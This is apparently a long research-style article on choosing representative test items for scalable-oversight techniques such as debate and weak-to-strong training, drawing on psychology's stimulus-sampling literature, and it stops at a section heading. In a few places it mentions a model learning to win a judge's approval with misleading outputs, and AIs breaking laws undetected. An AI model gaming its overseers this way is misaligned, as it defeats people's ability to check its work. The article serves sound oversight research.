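# Representative sampling of evaluation items for oversight techniques meant to work beyond human ability

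## What oversight evaluations measure and why the choice of items matters

An oversight technique is a procedure that lets people, or weaker AI models, judge or train a model on tasks they could not judge unaided. Researchers call the aim scalable oversight. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts, Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues emphasized supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Researchers test a technique on a set of items (single test cases, such as a question, an answer, a code change or a transcript) and count how often it leads to the correct verdict. How well that count predicts the technique's performance in later use depends on which items are in the set.

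Human raters need help because developers train current models on their judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works well while the raters can tell good outputs from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably decide whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Reviewers can also misjudge far smaller outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes raters who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if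 raters cannot separate true outputs from false ones, training rewards answers for sounding truthful.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria of success. People do many fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, rather than about difficulty alone. One example is deciding what an experiment on one model implies about the safety of the next. Random rating mistakes tend to average out over many ratings, but a mistake that all raters share stays in the training signal however many raters there are. Training for approval then leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

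### The techniques

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, the person or weaker model whose verdict the technique should improve, decides which agent said the most true and useful things. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one agent, Alice, says Alaska and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, which the two opponents have picked for its importance. Similarly, a novice at Go who cannot assess a single move can still count the score when two strong players have finished. In an analogy from complexity theory, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations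 can check answers to problems in the class NP directly. With optimal play over enough rounds of debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim to be tested in each setting.

In **consultancy**, one expert, the consultant, argues for a single answer without an opponent, while the judge asks questions and decides when to stop. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, a coin flip determines whether the consultant defends the correct answer or a wrong one. They designed it as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a rater also faces one unreliable expert, and it has become the usual comparison for debate. It also resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to a person deciding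 whether to accept one model's answer. The coin flip is less realistic, since a deployed model may be right much more than half the time. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the coin flip probably also makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

**Weak-to-strong training.** Burns and colleagues replace the human supervisor with a weak model, so the experiment needs no people. They fine-tune a small model (train it further for one task) on correct labels, then have it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They train a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they separately train the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The large model might learn to copy its supervisor's errors. The hope is that it already represents the relevant distinction, such as between code that does what the user asked and code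 that does not, and that flawed labels are enough to show it which distinction to use. Weak-to-strong training is therefore a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to report or use what it already knows, with few or no correct labels for the task.

In **easy-to-hard generalization**, developers keep the labels correct by training on easier problems that people can mark reliably, and hope the model also does well on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) explains that labels for specialised questions take longer to produce and contain more mistakes, which makes this approach attractive in practice. Researchers usually grade difficulty by a human measure, such as school year. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses competition mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. Levels 1 to 3 come with worked solutions and answers,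 and levels 4 and 5 with the questions alone. The experiment still depends on people knowing the answers to the level 5 problems.

**Unsupervised elicitation.** This family of methods uses no correct labels whatever. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that hang together. Their score for a labelled dataset D is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

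P(D), the mutual predictability, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives each label after seeing all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between them. Without the contradiction penalty, the search could give every example the same label, which is highly predictable but useless. The algorithm starts from a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it. The formula doesn't measure whether labels are true, so if the model represents another property of the items more strongly, such as the political leaning of a statement, the most coherent labels may follow that property. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) call such properties salient features in *Three Concrete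 Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

### The measures

Experiments on debate usually report judge accuracy, the share of items on which the judge reaches the correct verdict. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that this measure can reward the absence of oversight. If a model happens to be honest, a judge who believes everything will score very well, and the result won't show what would have happened had the model lied. They prefer the agent score difference, log p(true) − log p(false), where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after hearing a model argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing a model argue for that answer. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to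 1. Values of 0.8 and 0.6 give a difference of about 0.29, and any positive difference means that the model does better by being honest than by lying.

Many elicitation methods give each item a score, and whether an item is judged true depends on the chosen cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off because it measures only how the scores rank the items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two true items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false items score 0.6 and 0.2, the true item scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

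Macro-F1 is useful when one kind of item is rare. For each class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the items correctly put in the class, FP those wrongly put there, and FN those that belong there but went elsewhere. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes. Take 100 code changes, 5 of them malicious, and a judge who approves everything. The judge's accuracy is 95%. F1 is 190/195, or about 0.97, for the harmless changes and 0 for the malicious ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.49.

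Weak-to-strong experiments report the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns and colleagues introduced it, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out in a form equivalent to

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the supervisor's score, and "ceiling" is the score of the strong model trained on correct labels. With a weak score of 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a method that reaches 70%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A method that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative PGR. All three scores depend on the items, and when the gap between weak and ceiling is small, a small change in the method's score can change PGR a lot. In this example, one more percentage point for the method adds 0.05 to PGR. On a set where the supervisor scores 76% and the ceiling is still 80%, it would add 0.25.

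### The known-answer difficulty

All these measures require ground truth, the correct verdict on an item obtained independently of the technique under test. PGR requires it both to mark the answers and to train the ceiling model. But people want oversight techniques for tasks on which nobody has the ground truth. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ground-truth labels will not exist for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate, and say they use labels today for scientific purposes. Researchers can score a technique only on items whose answers someone knows, so every test set is a selected sample that favours the cases in which oversight is least necessary.

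A little arithmetic makes the consequence plain. The target population is the full set of cases, with their frequencies, to which a result should apply. Let k be the share of it whose answers someone can establish, a the technique's accuracy on that share, and u its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy over the whole population is k·a + (1 − k)·u. Even a test set that represents the checkable cases perfectly measures only a. The inflation, meaning the amount by which success on the test set exceeds success on the target population, is then

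a − [k·a + (1 − k)·u] = (1 − k)(a − u)

Suppose 40% of cases are checkable (k) and the technique is 85% accurate on them (a). If its accuracy on the uncheckable cases (u) is also 85%, inflation is zero. If u is 50%, the same as guessing between two answers, accuracy over the whole population is 64% and inflation is 21 percentage points. Where judges err systematically, u could fall below 50%. Doubling the number of test items would give a more precise estimate of a but add no information about u.

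There are reasons to expect a and u to differ. Burns and colleagues suspect that many of their test tasks had already appeared in some form in their models' pretraining data, for instance in online forums, while superhuman knowledge may never appear in any text and may be harder to draw out. The bias can also run the other way. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that, on the original theory of debate, extra rounds help only on problems with a deeper structure of argument and counterargument, so a set of simple questions could hide a real advantage. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger in a given case, and the uncheckable items cannot be scored to find out. Researchers have devised stand-ins for the missing expertise, such as sandwiching, in which non-experts use a technique on questions that experts can mark. These help, but someone still has to argue that the stand-in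 resembles the real task.

Deployment will not necessarily expose a mistake either. In most engineering, a visible failure eventually reveals a bad test. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AIs that break the law in ways humans would not notice. If the method is inadequate, the lack of labels that prevented a proper test also hides the violations it misses, possibly until one of them is catastrophic.

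### These items, similar items, and deployment

Suppose judges who follow a debate reach the correct verdict on 170 of 200 code changes, an accuracy of 85%. People might use that figure to answer any of three questions.

- Does the technique work on these 200 changes?
- Does it work on other changes of the same kind?
- Does it work on the changes that reviewers will meet in deployment?

NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is success on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is success on similar questions. For the 200 changes themselves, the only uncertainty is that judges and models might behave differently on a second run. A claim about similar changes is also uncertain because a different sample could have given a different result. If the evaluators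 picked their items at random from a large pool, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), about 2.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval for the pool runs from roughly 80% to 90%.

That interval applies to deployment only if the pool resembles deployment. If the 200 changes were short student exercises, but reviewers will face a strong model's edits to a large codebase, more exercises would shrink the interval around the wrong quantity. For their coding tests in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used one held-out set with the same easy-to-medium difficulty as the training problems and another that ran from medium-hard to very hard. Separately, they tried a method from their chat experiments on a production model, using the company's own training infrastructure. Most evaluations are much less thorough. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*,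 an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

The deployment cases for oversight techniques are not obvious. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production, so there may be no log of past cases to consult. The relevant cases also depend on the intended use. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish techniques that shape a model during training from those that catch a false statement at the moment of use. A judge used during training sees outputs from a model that is adapting to that judge's weaknesses, and a set of ordinary user requests would represent those outputs badly.

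An evaluation must go through the steps below to support a claim about deployment. Much of the theory behind these steps comes from psychology, where Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations from the environment they want to generalize to.

1. Define the target population, including how often each kind of case occurs.
2. Draw items from a list or log that covers this population, and weight them to match it.
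3. Obtain correct answers without keeping only the items that are easy to check.
4. Look for properties of the dataset that inflate success.
5. Analyse the results in a way that treats the items as a sample.
6. Test whether success carries over to deployment.

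## What psychology learned about sampling stimuli

In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard. They wanted to draw conclusions about both people and situations in general, but they tested many people in only one or two situations invented for the laboratory. He proposed sampling situations as well as people, which he called representative design. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) trace the argument and its later history in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. They add that psychologists rarely sample people at random either, and mostly use students.

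### Brunswik's argument

Brunswik also objected to how experimenters built situations, so using more of them would not have satisfied him. In systematic design, the standard method, an experimenter varies one or a few factors and holds the others constant. In a classic task on size perception, observers judge objects that all stand at the same distance. A larger object then always casts a larger image on the retina, so nobody can tell whether the observers are responding to the size of the object or the size of its image. Brunswik said that such an experiment artificially ties variables together.

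A factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another, has the opposite fault. It removes correlations that exist in real life, and it can produce combinations that never occur. Suppose that in a company's log 80% of tidy code changes are correct and 80% of untidy ones are wrong. A reviewer who approves every tidy change and rejects every untidy one is right about 80% of these changes, but would score only 50% on a test set with equal numbers of tidy-correct, tidy-wrong, untidy-correct and untidy-wrong changes.

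Brunswik's lens model of judgement explains why he cared about this. In the model, a person judges a fact they cannot observe, such as whether a defendant will abscond if granted bail, from cues they can observe, such as the defendant's age, the offence and ties to the community. Lines drawn from the fact to the cues and on to the judgement spread out and then converge, like light through a lens. Each cue's validity is its correlation with the hidden fact. The person's achievement is the correlation, over many cases, between their judgements and the facts. Even in the bail example some of the facts are missing, because only defendants who get bail have the chance to abscond. Cues also correlate with one another, which lets people substitute one for another when information is lacking. Brunswik thought people learn all these relations from their surroundings. If an experimenter's items change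 the relations, the experiment no longer measures how well people judge in the world they know.

Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the validity of a cue. Many psychologists now use the phrase to mean that an experiment resembles real life, a change that Dhami and colleagues regret.

Brunswik's best-known demonstration appeared in 1944. Over four weeks, an experimenter followed a graduate student through her day and interrupted her at random moments in 180 situations, on the street, on campus, in the laboratory and at home. Each time, she picked out the object most conspicuous to her and estimated its size. The experimenter also estimated it, then measured the object. The study reversed the usual imbalance by sampling many situations and one person. Brunswik conceded that he had not precisely defined the class of situations he sampled from, and what a person finds conspicuous depends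 partly on attention and mood.

He listed three ways to achieve a representative design.

- **Random sampling** from a defined population of stimuli was his preference, with a sample large enough to reflect the population.
- **Canvassing** means filling quotas or strata, or taking what is at hand. Brunswik thought it gave only a "primitive type of coverage". (Survey statisticians rate stratified sampling more highly when the draws within each stratum are random.)
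- **Complete coverage** of the population would be ideal, but he recognized that it might be infeasible.

His student Kenneth Hammond added a fourth: constructing artificial cases that preserve the statistical properties of real ones. To study how 21 highway engineers judge road safety, Hammond's team described 40 highways by ten cues, and took the cues' values and correlations from highway records and videotapes. This takes a lot of work, and few people did it. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 42 studies by followers of Brunswik that used hypothetical cases. In 79% of them, the researchers crossed the cues in a factorial design, and none of those researchers then discarded the unrealistic combinations. An evaluator who writes synthetic test items for an oversight technique has the same work to do and will be tempted to skip it.

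Early evidence on whether representative design changes results was mixed. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared people's judgement policies on representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported differences and three did not. In one study, seven livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven cues when they rated hypothetical pigs on paper, and fewer than three when they rated pigs in photographs. But they rated 64 pigs on paper and only eight in photographs, too few for many cues to reach statistical significance even if the experts used them.

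### Overconfidence as a test case

Research on overconfidence supplied much more data. In the usual experiment, people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. Psychologists had measured it many times by 1990, and most considered it a defect in human reasoning.

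*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) suggests that people can appear overconfident because of how test questions are chosen. Someone who does not know which of two German cities is larger may rely on a cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top national league. Among large West German cities, when only one of a pair had such a team, that city was the larger in 91% of cases. A person who has learned this will choose the city with the team, report 91% confidence, and be right about 91% of the time on randomly chosen pairs of this sort. If a test writer instead picks equal numbers of pairs on which the cue succeeds and fails, the same person will still report 91% confidence but get only 50% right, and so appear overconfident by 41 percentage points. Test writers do like questions with surprising answers, such as whether New York or Rome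 is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong.

To test the idea, Gigerenzer and colleagues listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and asked 80 students about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They were overconfident by 13.8 points on the general-knowledge questions and underconfident by 0.9 points on the city pairs. A warning about overconfidence made no difference, and a prize for the best performance, if anything, raised confidence. A second experiment used 97 new students and a fresh draw of 21 cities. Depending on the response scale, overconfidence was 1.8 or 3.7 points on the city pairs, compared with 16.4 or 14.4 on the selected general-knowledge questions.

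Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin objected in 1992 that the city questions were simply easier. Students had answered 72% of them correctly, compared with 53% of the general-knowledge questions, and psychologists already knew that overconfidence grows with difficulty. Tversky and Griffin also asked people about three attributes of US states: population, voting rate and education level. People got between 49% and 68% of these questions right, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

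Gigerenzer and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They had picked out 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and overconfidence came back. They took this to show that selection produces overconfidence whatever the subject matter. But a critic could cite the same result as proof that difficulty was the cause, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations, because selecting hard questions also makes the test harder.

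Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, gathered results from 95 studies with selected questions and 35 with representative ones. They counted a set of questions as representative only if the original researchers had defined a population of questions and drawn from it at random.

| Data | Kind of items | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
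|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, first experiment | selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| | representative | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Juslin and colleagues, review | selected (95 samples) | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| | representative (35 samples) | 73% | 72% | 1 |

In the review, mean confidence is the same for both kinds of question, but accuracy differs. This is what we would expect if people carry over the confidence that suits ordinary questions and do not notice when someone has chosen awkward ones.

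To answer Griffin and Tversky's objection, Juslin and colleagues compared sets of equal difficulty, on which people averaged 65% correct. Overconfidence was 10 points for the 29 selected sets and 5 points for the 12 representative ones. They also argued that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence comes from how the two are measured. The confidence scale starts at 50%, so people who get half the answers right can only look well calibrated or overconfident. Accuracy is also used both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy, so when chance lowers accuracy on a set, its measured difficulty and overconfidence both rise. In the 17 representative samples from their own laboratory, correcting for these two problems reduced the slope of overconfidence on accuracy from −0.63 to −0.20, which they could not distinguish from zero.

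The reply is partly right. Matching for difficulty shrank the gap between selected and representative sets from 8 points to 5, so difficulty may explain some of it, and hard representative sets still showed a little overconfidence. The comparison also rests on only 12 such sets, and the studies differed in other ways. Even so, how researchers picked their questions shifted the result enough to change what psychologists concluded about human reasoning. Selection could also shift the result the other way, since a test made up of pairs on which the football cue works would make the same students look underconfident.

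### When confidence points the wrong way

People answer most representative questions correctly, and that can mislead researchers too. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) looked at whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. This is separate from overconfidence, since someone can be far too confident in all their answers and still be slightly more confident in the right ones.

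Many studies had found that people have this ability. In one of Koriat's own, from 1975, people guessed how pairs of antonyms in unfamiliar languages matched their English translations, such as whether "tuun" meant "deep" and "luk" meant "shallow" or the reverse. Their guesses beat chance, and the more confident ones were more often right. A year later he repeated the task and deliberately added pairs that most people would match wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

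The 2018 article combines 16 experiments of this kind, 11 of them from Koriat's laboratory. The tasks included general knowledge, comparing the lengths of lines, remembering sentences and predicting other people's preferences. For most of the experiments, Koriat divided the items by whether the majority of participants had answered correctly. Participants were more confident when correct on items that most people got right, and more confident when wrong on items that most people got wrong. This pattern held in every experiment, although in two of the memory experiments people still got the misleading items right slightly more than half the time.

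Koriat then built a set with 62 items of each kind and gave it to 120 students.

| Items | Correct | Mean confidence | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 68.6% | 70.0% | 0.600 |
| Most people wrong | 31.0% | 69.8% | 0.432 |
| All items | 49.8% | 69.9% | 0.516 |

AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Over the whole balanced set, confidence was nearly useless as a guide to correctness. On a separate set of geography questions Koriat had sampled at random, AUROC was 0.674. A researcher with only the random sample would conclude that people can tell when they are right. When Koriat rescored the balanced set as though the majority answer were always correct, AUROC rose to 0.591, which shows that confidence was tracking how popular an answer was.

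His explanation is that people think of a few considerations and feel confident when these agree. Since people with similar experience think of similar considerations, an answer that one person feels confident in is usually the one that others choose. In ordinary life the popular answer is usually right, so this feeling of confidence is useful. Unsupervised elicitation relies on a similar assumption when it searches for labels that predict one another.

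Several common ways of using human judges depend on the judges' confidence. An evaluator may discard verdicts that judges are unsure of, give confident judges more weight, or send only the doubtful items to an expert. These invented figures illustrate how the mix of items affects the first method when the evaluator keeps only highly confident verdicts. Judges are right on 80% of ordinary items and 30% of misleading ones. On ordinary items, they are highly confident in 70% of their right verdicts and 40% of their wrong ones. On misleading items, those figures are 40% and 70%.

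| Share of misleading items | Accuracy of all verdicts | Accuracy of confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 77.5% | 84.3% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 54.4% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 19.7% |

On a test set with few misleading items, the filter looks like an improvement of about seven points. When half the items are misleading it doesn't help, and when more than half are, it does harm. In other work that Koriat cites, group discussion improved people's answers to items that most of them got right and worsened their answers to misleading ones. People also lost money when they bet on their answers to misleading items.

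No one knows how common misleading items, the ones most judges get wrong, will be in AI oversight. Evolution or experience had prepared Koriat's participants for the judgments they made. Someone reviewing a strong model's work may have no such preparation, and a model that has learned to win a judge's approval may produce misleading items far more often than they occur naturally. This is an extrapolation from studies of quizzes and line lengths, but it is a reason to measure judges' confidence on misleading items before relying on that confidence.

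### Too few stimuli

Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argued that psychologists had underestimated the damage from using only one or two stimuli. The usual worry was that an effect found with one stimulus might not generalize to others. Wells and Windschitl pointed to a threat to construct validity, which is whether an experiment tests what it claims to test. Suppose a study uses one male and one female experimenter, and participants return more money to the woman. The result may be due to sex, or to anything else that distinguishes these two people. Testing a thousand participants would not help, because the study would still include only one man and one woman as experimenters.

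Research on child witnesses had this problem. Some researchers found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference, and some found that jurors believed children more. Each had typically filmed one child and one adult reading the same script. In 1989 Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people rate each witness. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier researchers had mostly been comparing individuals rather than age groups.

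Two stimuli per category are not much better. Suppose child and adult witnesses do not differ as groups, and a researcher films two of each. Ranking the four by credibility gives six equally likely orders of child and adult, and in two of them both members of one group rank above both members of the other. So there is a one in three chance of a clean separation that is due only to which witnesses were filmed, and with enough jurors it will be statistically significant. With n witnesses per group, the chance is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n from 2n, which is 1 in 10 for three per group and 1 in 126 for five.

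A small set of stimuli can show the reverse of a real difference, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. In their example, 14 children and 14 adults are spread evenly along a scale of credibility, the adults are higher on average, and the two groups share half their range. The chance that a randomly chosen child and a randomly chosen adult both fall in the shared half is ½ × ½, or 25%. When both do, the child is more credible with a probability of 3/7, allowing for ties. The child is therefore more credible in 10.7% of random pairs. Adding participants makes the error more likely to reach statistical significance.

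Psychologists easily overlook that a study has sampled too few stimuli. Wells and Windschitl asked colleagues and students to look for flaws in a fictional study, in which passers-by gave directions to a male accomplice 88% of the time and to a female accomplice 57% of the time. Fewer than 15% of the faculty members who replied mentioned that the study used only one man and one woman. When the description named the accomplices as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% mentioned it.

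In oversight experiments, it also helps to replace the name of a subject with the name of the dataset that represented it. If each subject was represented by one dataset, "debate helps on reading comprehension but not on mathematics" is a finding about those two datasets, which may also differ in length, answer format or the quality of their wrong answers. Testing hundreds of questions from each would not show which difference produced the result. Comparing debate with consultancy on the same questions is safer because the peculiarities of the questions affect both conditions. A narrow choice of items still limits how far that result generalizes, but it does not create a rival explanation in the same way.

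Where stimuli plausibly vary, Wells and Windschitl ask researchers to sample several if they can, or else to argue that the one they used is typical. They recommend treating stimuli as a random factor in the analysis, as researchers do with participants. They give no rule for how many stimuli are enough, and they accept that a truly random sample is often impossible.

### Which world, and whether to represent it

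The result of random sampling can depend on which population the items are drawn from. Hoffrage and Hertwig (2006), in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, showed this with the same kind of question that had made overconfidence disappear. Austrian students judged which of two US cities was larger. For ten students, the experimenter drew cities at random from those with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and for another ten, from those with more than 400,000. Overconfidence was −1.6 points in the first group and 12.1 in the second.

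Both samples were random, and both populations of cities were reasonable choices. The students were more confident about the bigger cities, apparently because they recognized more of the names. But recognizing a name was a poorer guide to size among those cities. When a student had heard of only one city in a pair, that city was the larger one 77% of the time in the wider population and 69% of the time among the bigger cities. Accuracy fell from 72% to 62%. The groups were small, but overconfidence was also about 11 and 10 points higher for the bigger cities in two further comparisons where the experimenter controlled how cities were paired.

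Hoffrage, who worked on the 1991 experiments, acknowledges with Hertwig that the team did not know of this dependence when it set its cut-off at 100,000. The validity of cues changes with the cut-off among German cities too. The cue of whether a city has an intercity railway station is right 77% of the time among cities above 100,000 inhabitants and never among those above 300,000. Describing test items as a random sample is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator also states what population they came from and why its boundary lies where it does. It is harder to decide where that boundary should lie for AI oversight than for cities.

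A more radical criticism is that experimenters should not try to represent anything. Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025), in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, argue that psychologists choose stimuli unsystematically, without documentation and in ways that others could not reproduce. Brunswik would have agreed, but they propose a different remedy. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose stimuli for internal validity, meaning that the stimuli produce an effect for the reason the researcher has in mind, and worry less about whether other stimuli would show an effect of the same size. On this view, five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many situations, whereas methodologists concerned with generalization have asked for dozens or hundreds.

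Their procedure for choosing stimuli, Mix-and-Match, is a form of stratified sampling. Researchers divide the possible stimuli into groups, draw from each by steps that another team could repeat, and report what they did on a disclosure form. Suppose researchers want to test whether debate helps judges because the opponent exposes false quotations. One stratum could contain questions where defending the wrong answer requires a false quotation, and another could contain questions where it requires a faulty inference. The set would then include enough of both to show whether debate helps on the questions where the explanation predicts it will, even if one kind is rare in practice.

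Stimulus plots are the companion tool for analysis. One panel shows the mean result for each stimulus in each condition. The other shows the effect for each stimulus, from smallest to largest, against the spread that chance alone would produce if all the true effects were equal. The line showing this expected spread slopes upward because chance makes the measured effects differ, just as five people who each toss 20 coins will rarely all get ten heads.

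Simonsohn applies the plots to two published studies. In one, participants read 20 pairs of stories about a secret misdeed and judged whether it was acceptable to reveal it. On average they found it more acceptable when the misdeed was intentional, with means of 3.20 and 2.55, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to get him help, which has little to do with punishing misdeeds. In the other study, participants chose partners from photographs. On average, an expansive pose seemed not to help Black partners, whom participants chose 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But pose had a significant effect for about half the individual partners, helping some and hurting others. Participants chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted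 pose and 13% in an expansive one. Debate could likewise show an average gain of zero while helping on some questions and misleading on others.

Mix-and-Match follows Brunswik in using several stimuli and choosing them by a rule rather than by the experimenter's taste, but it doesn't require them to occur in the experiment as often as they do in life. Matching stimuli across conditions so that they differ only in the factor of interest also breaks natural correlations, which Brunswik wanted to preserve. Koriat similarly defends systematic design as a way to find out how confidence works, but concedes that describing everyday performance requires representative items.

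How closely an evaluator must follow Brunswik depends on the claim being tested. A small, carefully varied set of items may be the best way to test a causal claim, such as "Debate helps because the opponent exposes false quotations." Testing a claim about a rate, such as "Judges who use debate will be right 85% of the time," requires knowing how often each kind of case occurs in deployment. Suppose judges using debate are right on 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of misleading ones, and one deployment case in ten is misleading. A test set with equal numbers of each gives 65%, while the rate in deployment is 85%. If half the deployment cases are misleading, 65% is the correct figure. Accuracy on each kind of case is the same in both situations, so the evaluator has to know the mix of cases in deployment to predict the overall rate.

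## Defining the cases the result should apply to

Evaluators can match the mix of cases in deployment only if they first write down which cases count. Benchmark developers often skip this step. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Some developers reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

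### What to write down

A usable definition of the target population specifies what counts as one case, who makes the requests, which model answers them, who judges the answers, and what period the definition covers.

The sampling unit could be a question, an answer or an agent's whole run. A question alone is rarely enough for an oversight technique, because the judge assesses a model's reply, and one model's wrong answer may be much harder to spot than another's. The choice between single outputs and whole runs changes the base rate, the share of items that are faulty. Suppose a run contains 20 code changes, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious fault. The base rate is then 2% for changes but 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, for runs. A judge who approves everything judges 98% of changes correctly but only about 67% of runs.

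The unit also affects which kinds of use dominate a sample. The Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. An evaluator who samples messages would therefore pick up the typical chat post about 13 times as often as one who samples conversations.

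The stakes depend partly on who is asking. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarizes a Stanford study in which people delegated consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of conversations. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal and financial questions. Trivia questions would represent those users badly. Questions may also come from another AI agent.

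**The model that answers** can differ between products of the same company. Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions in the June data but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, another agent product. A test set drawn from chat would contain mostly other models' work.

The definition should include the judge because difficulty depends on who is checking and for how long. A cryptographer with a free afternoon may find a fault that a general reviewer would miss in ten minutes. Some outputs may have no judge. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours interactively for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An evaluator therefore has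 to decide whether the population is everything the agents produce or only what somebody opens.

The mix of conversations depends on the period sampled. In the June data, personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Just before the US filing deadline in April, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the Index each relied on seven days of data, and a week in mid-April would have overstated how common tax questions usually are.

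No definition is correct for every purpose, but Hoffrage and Hertwig suggest practical ways to set the boundary. Researchers can choose a population small enough to list completely, such as all African states, or measure how often people actually meet each kind of case. An evaluator could list every change made to one piece of software in a month. The result would apply to a narrow population, but readers would know which cases it covered.

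### All traffic or the cases where judges need help

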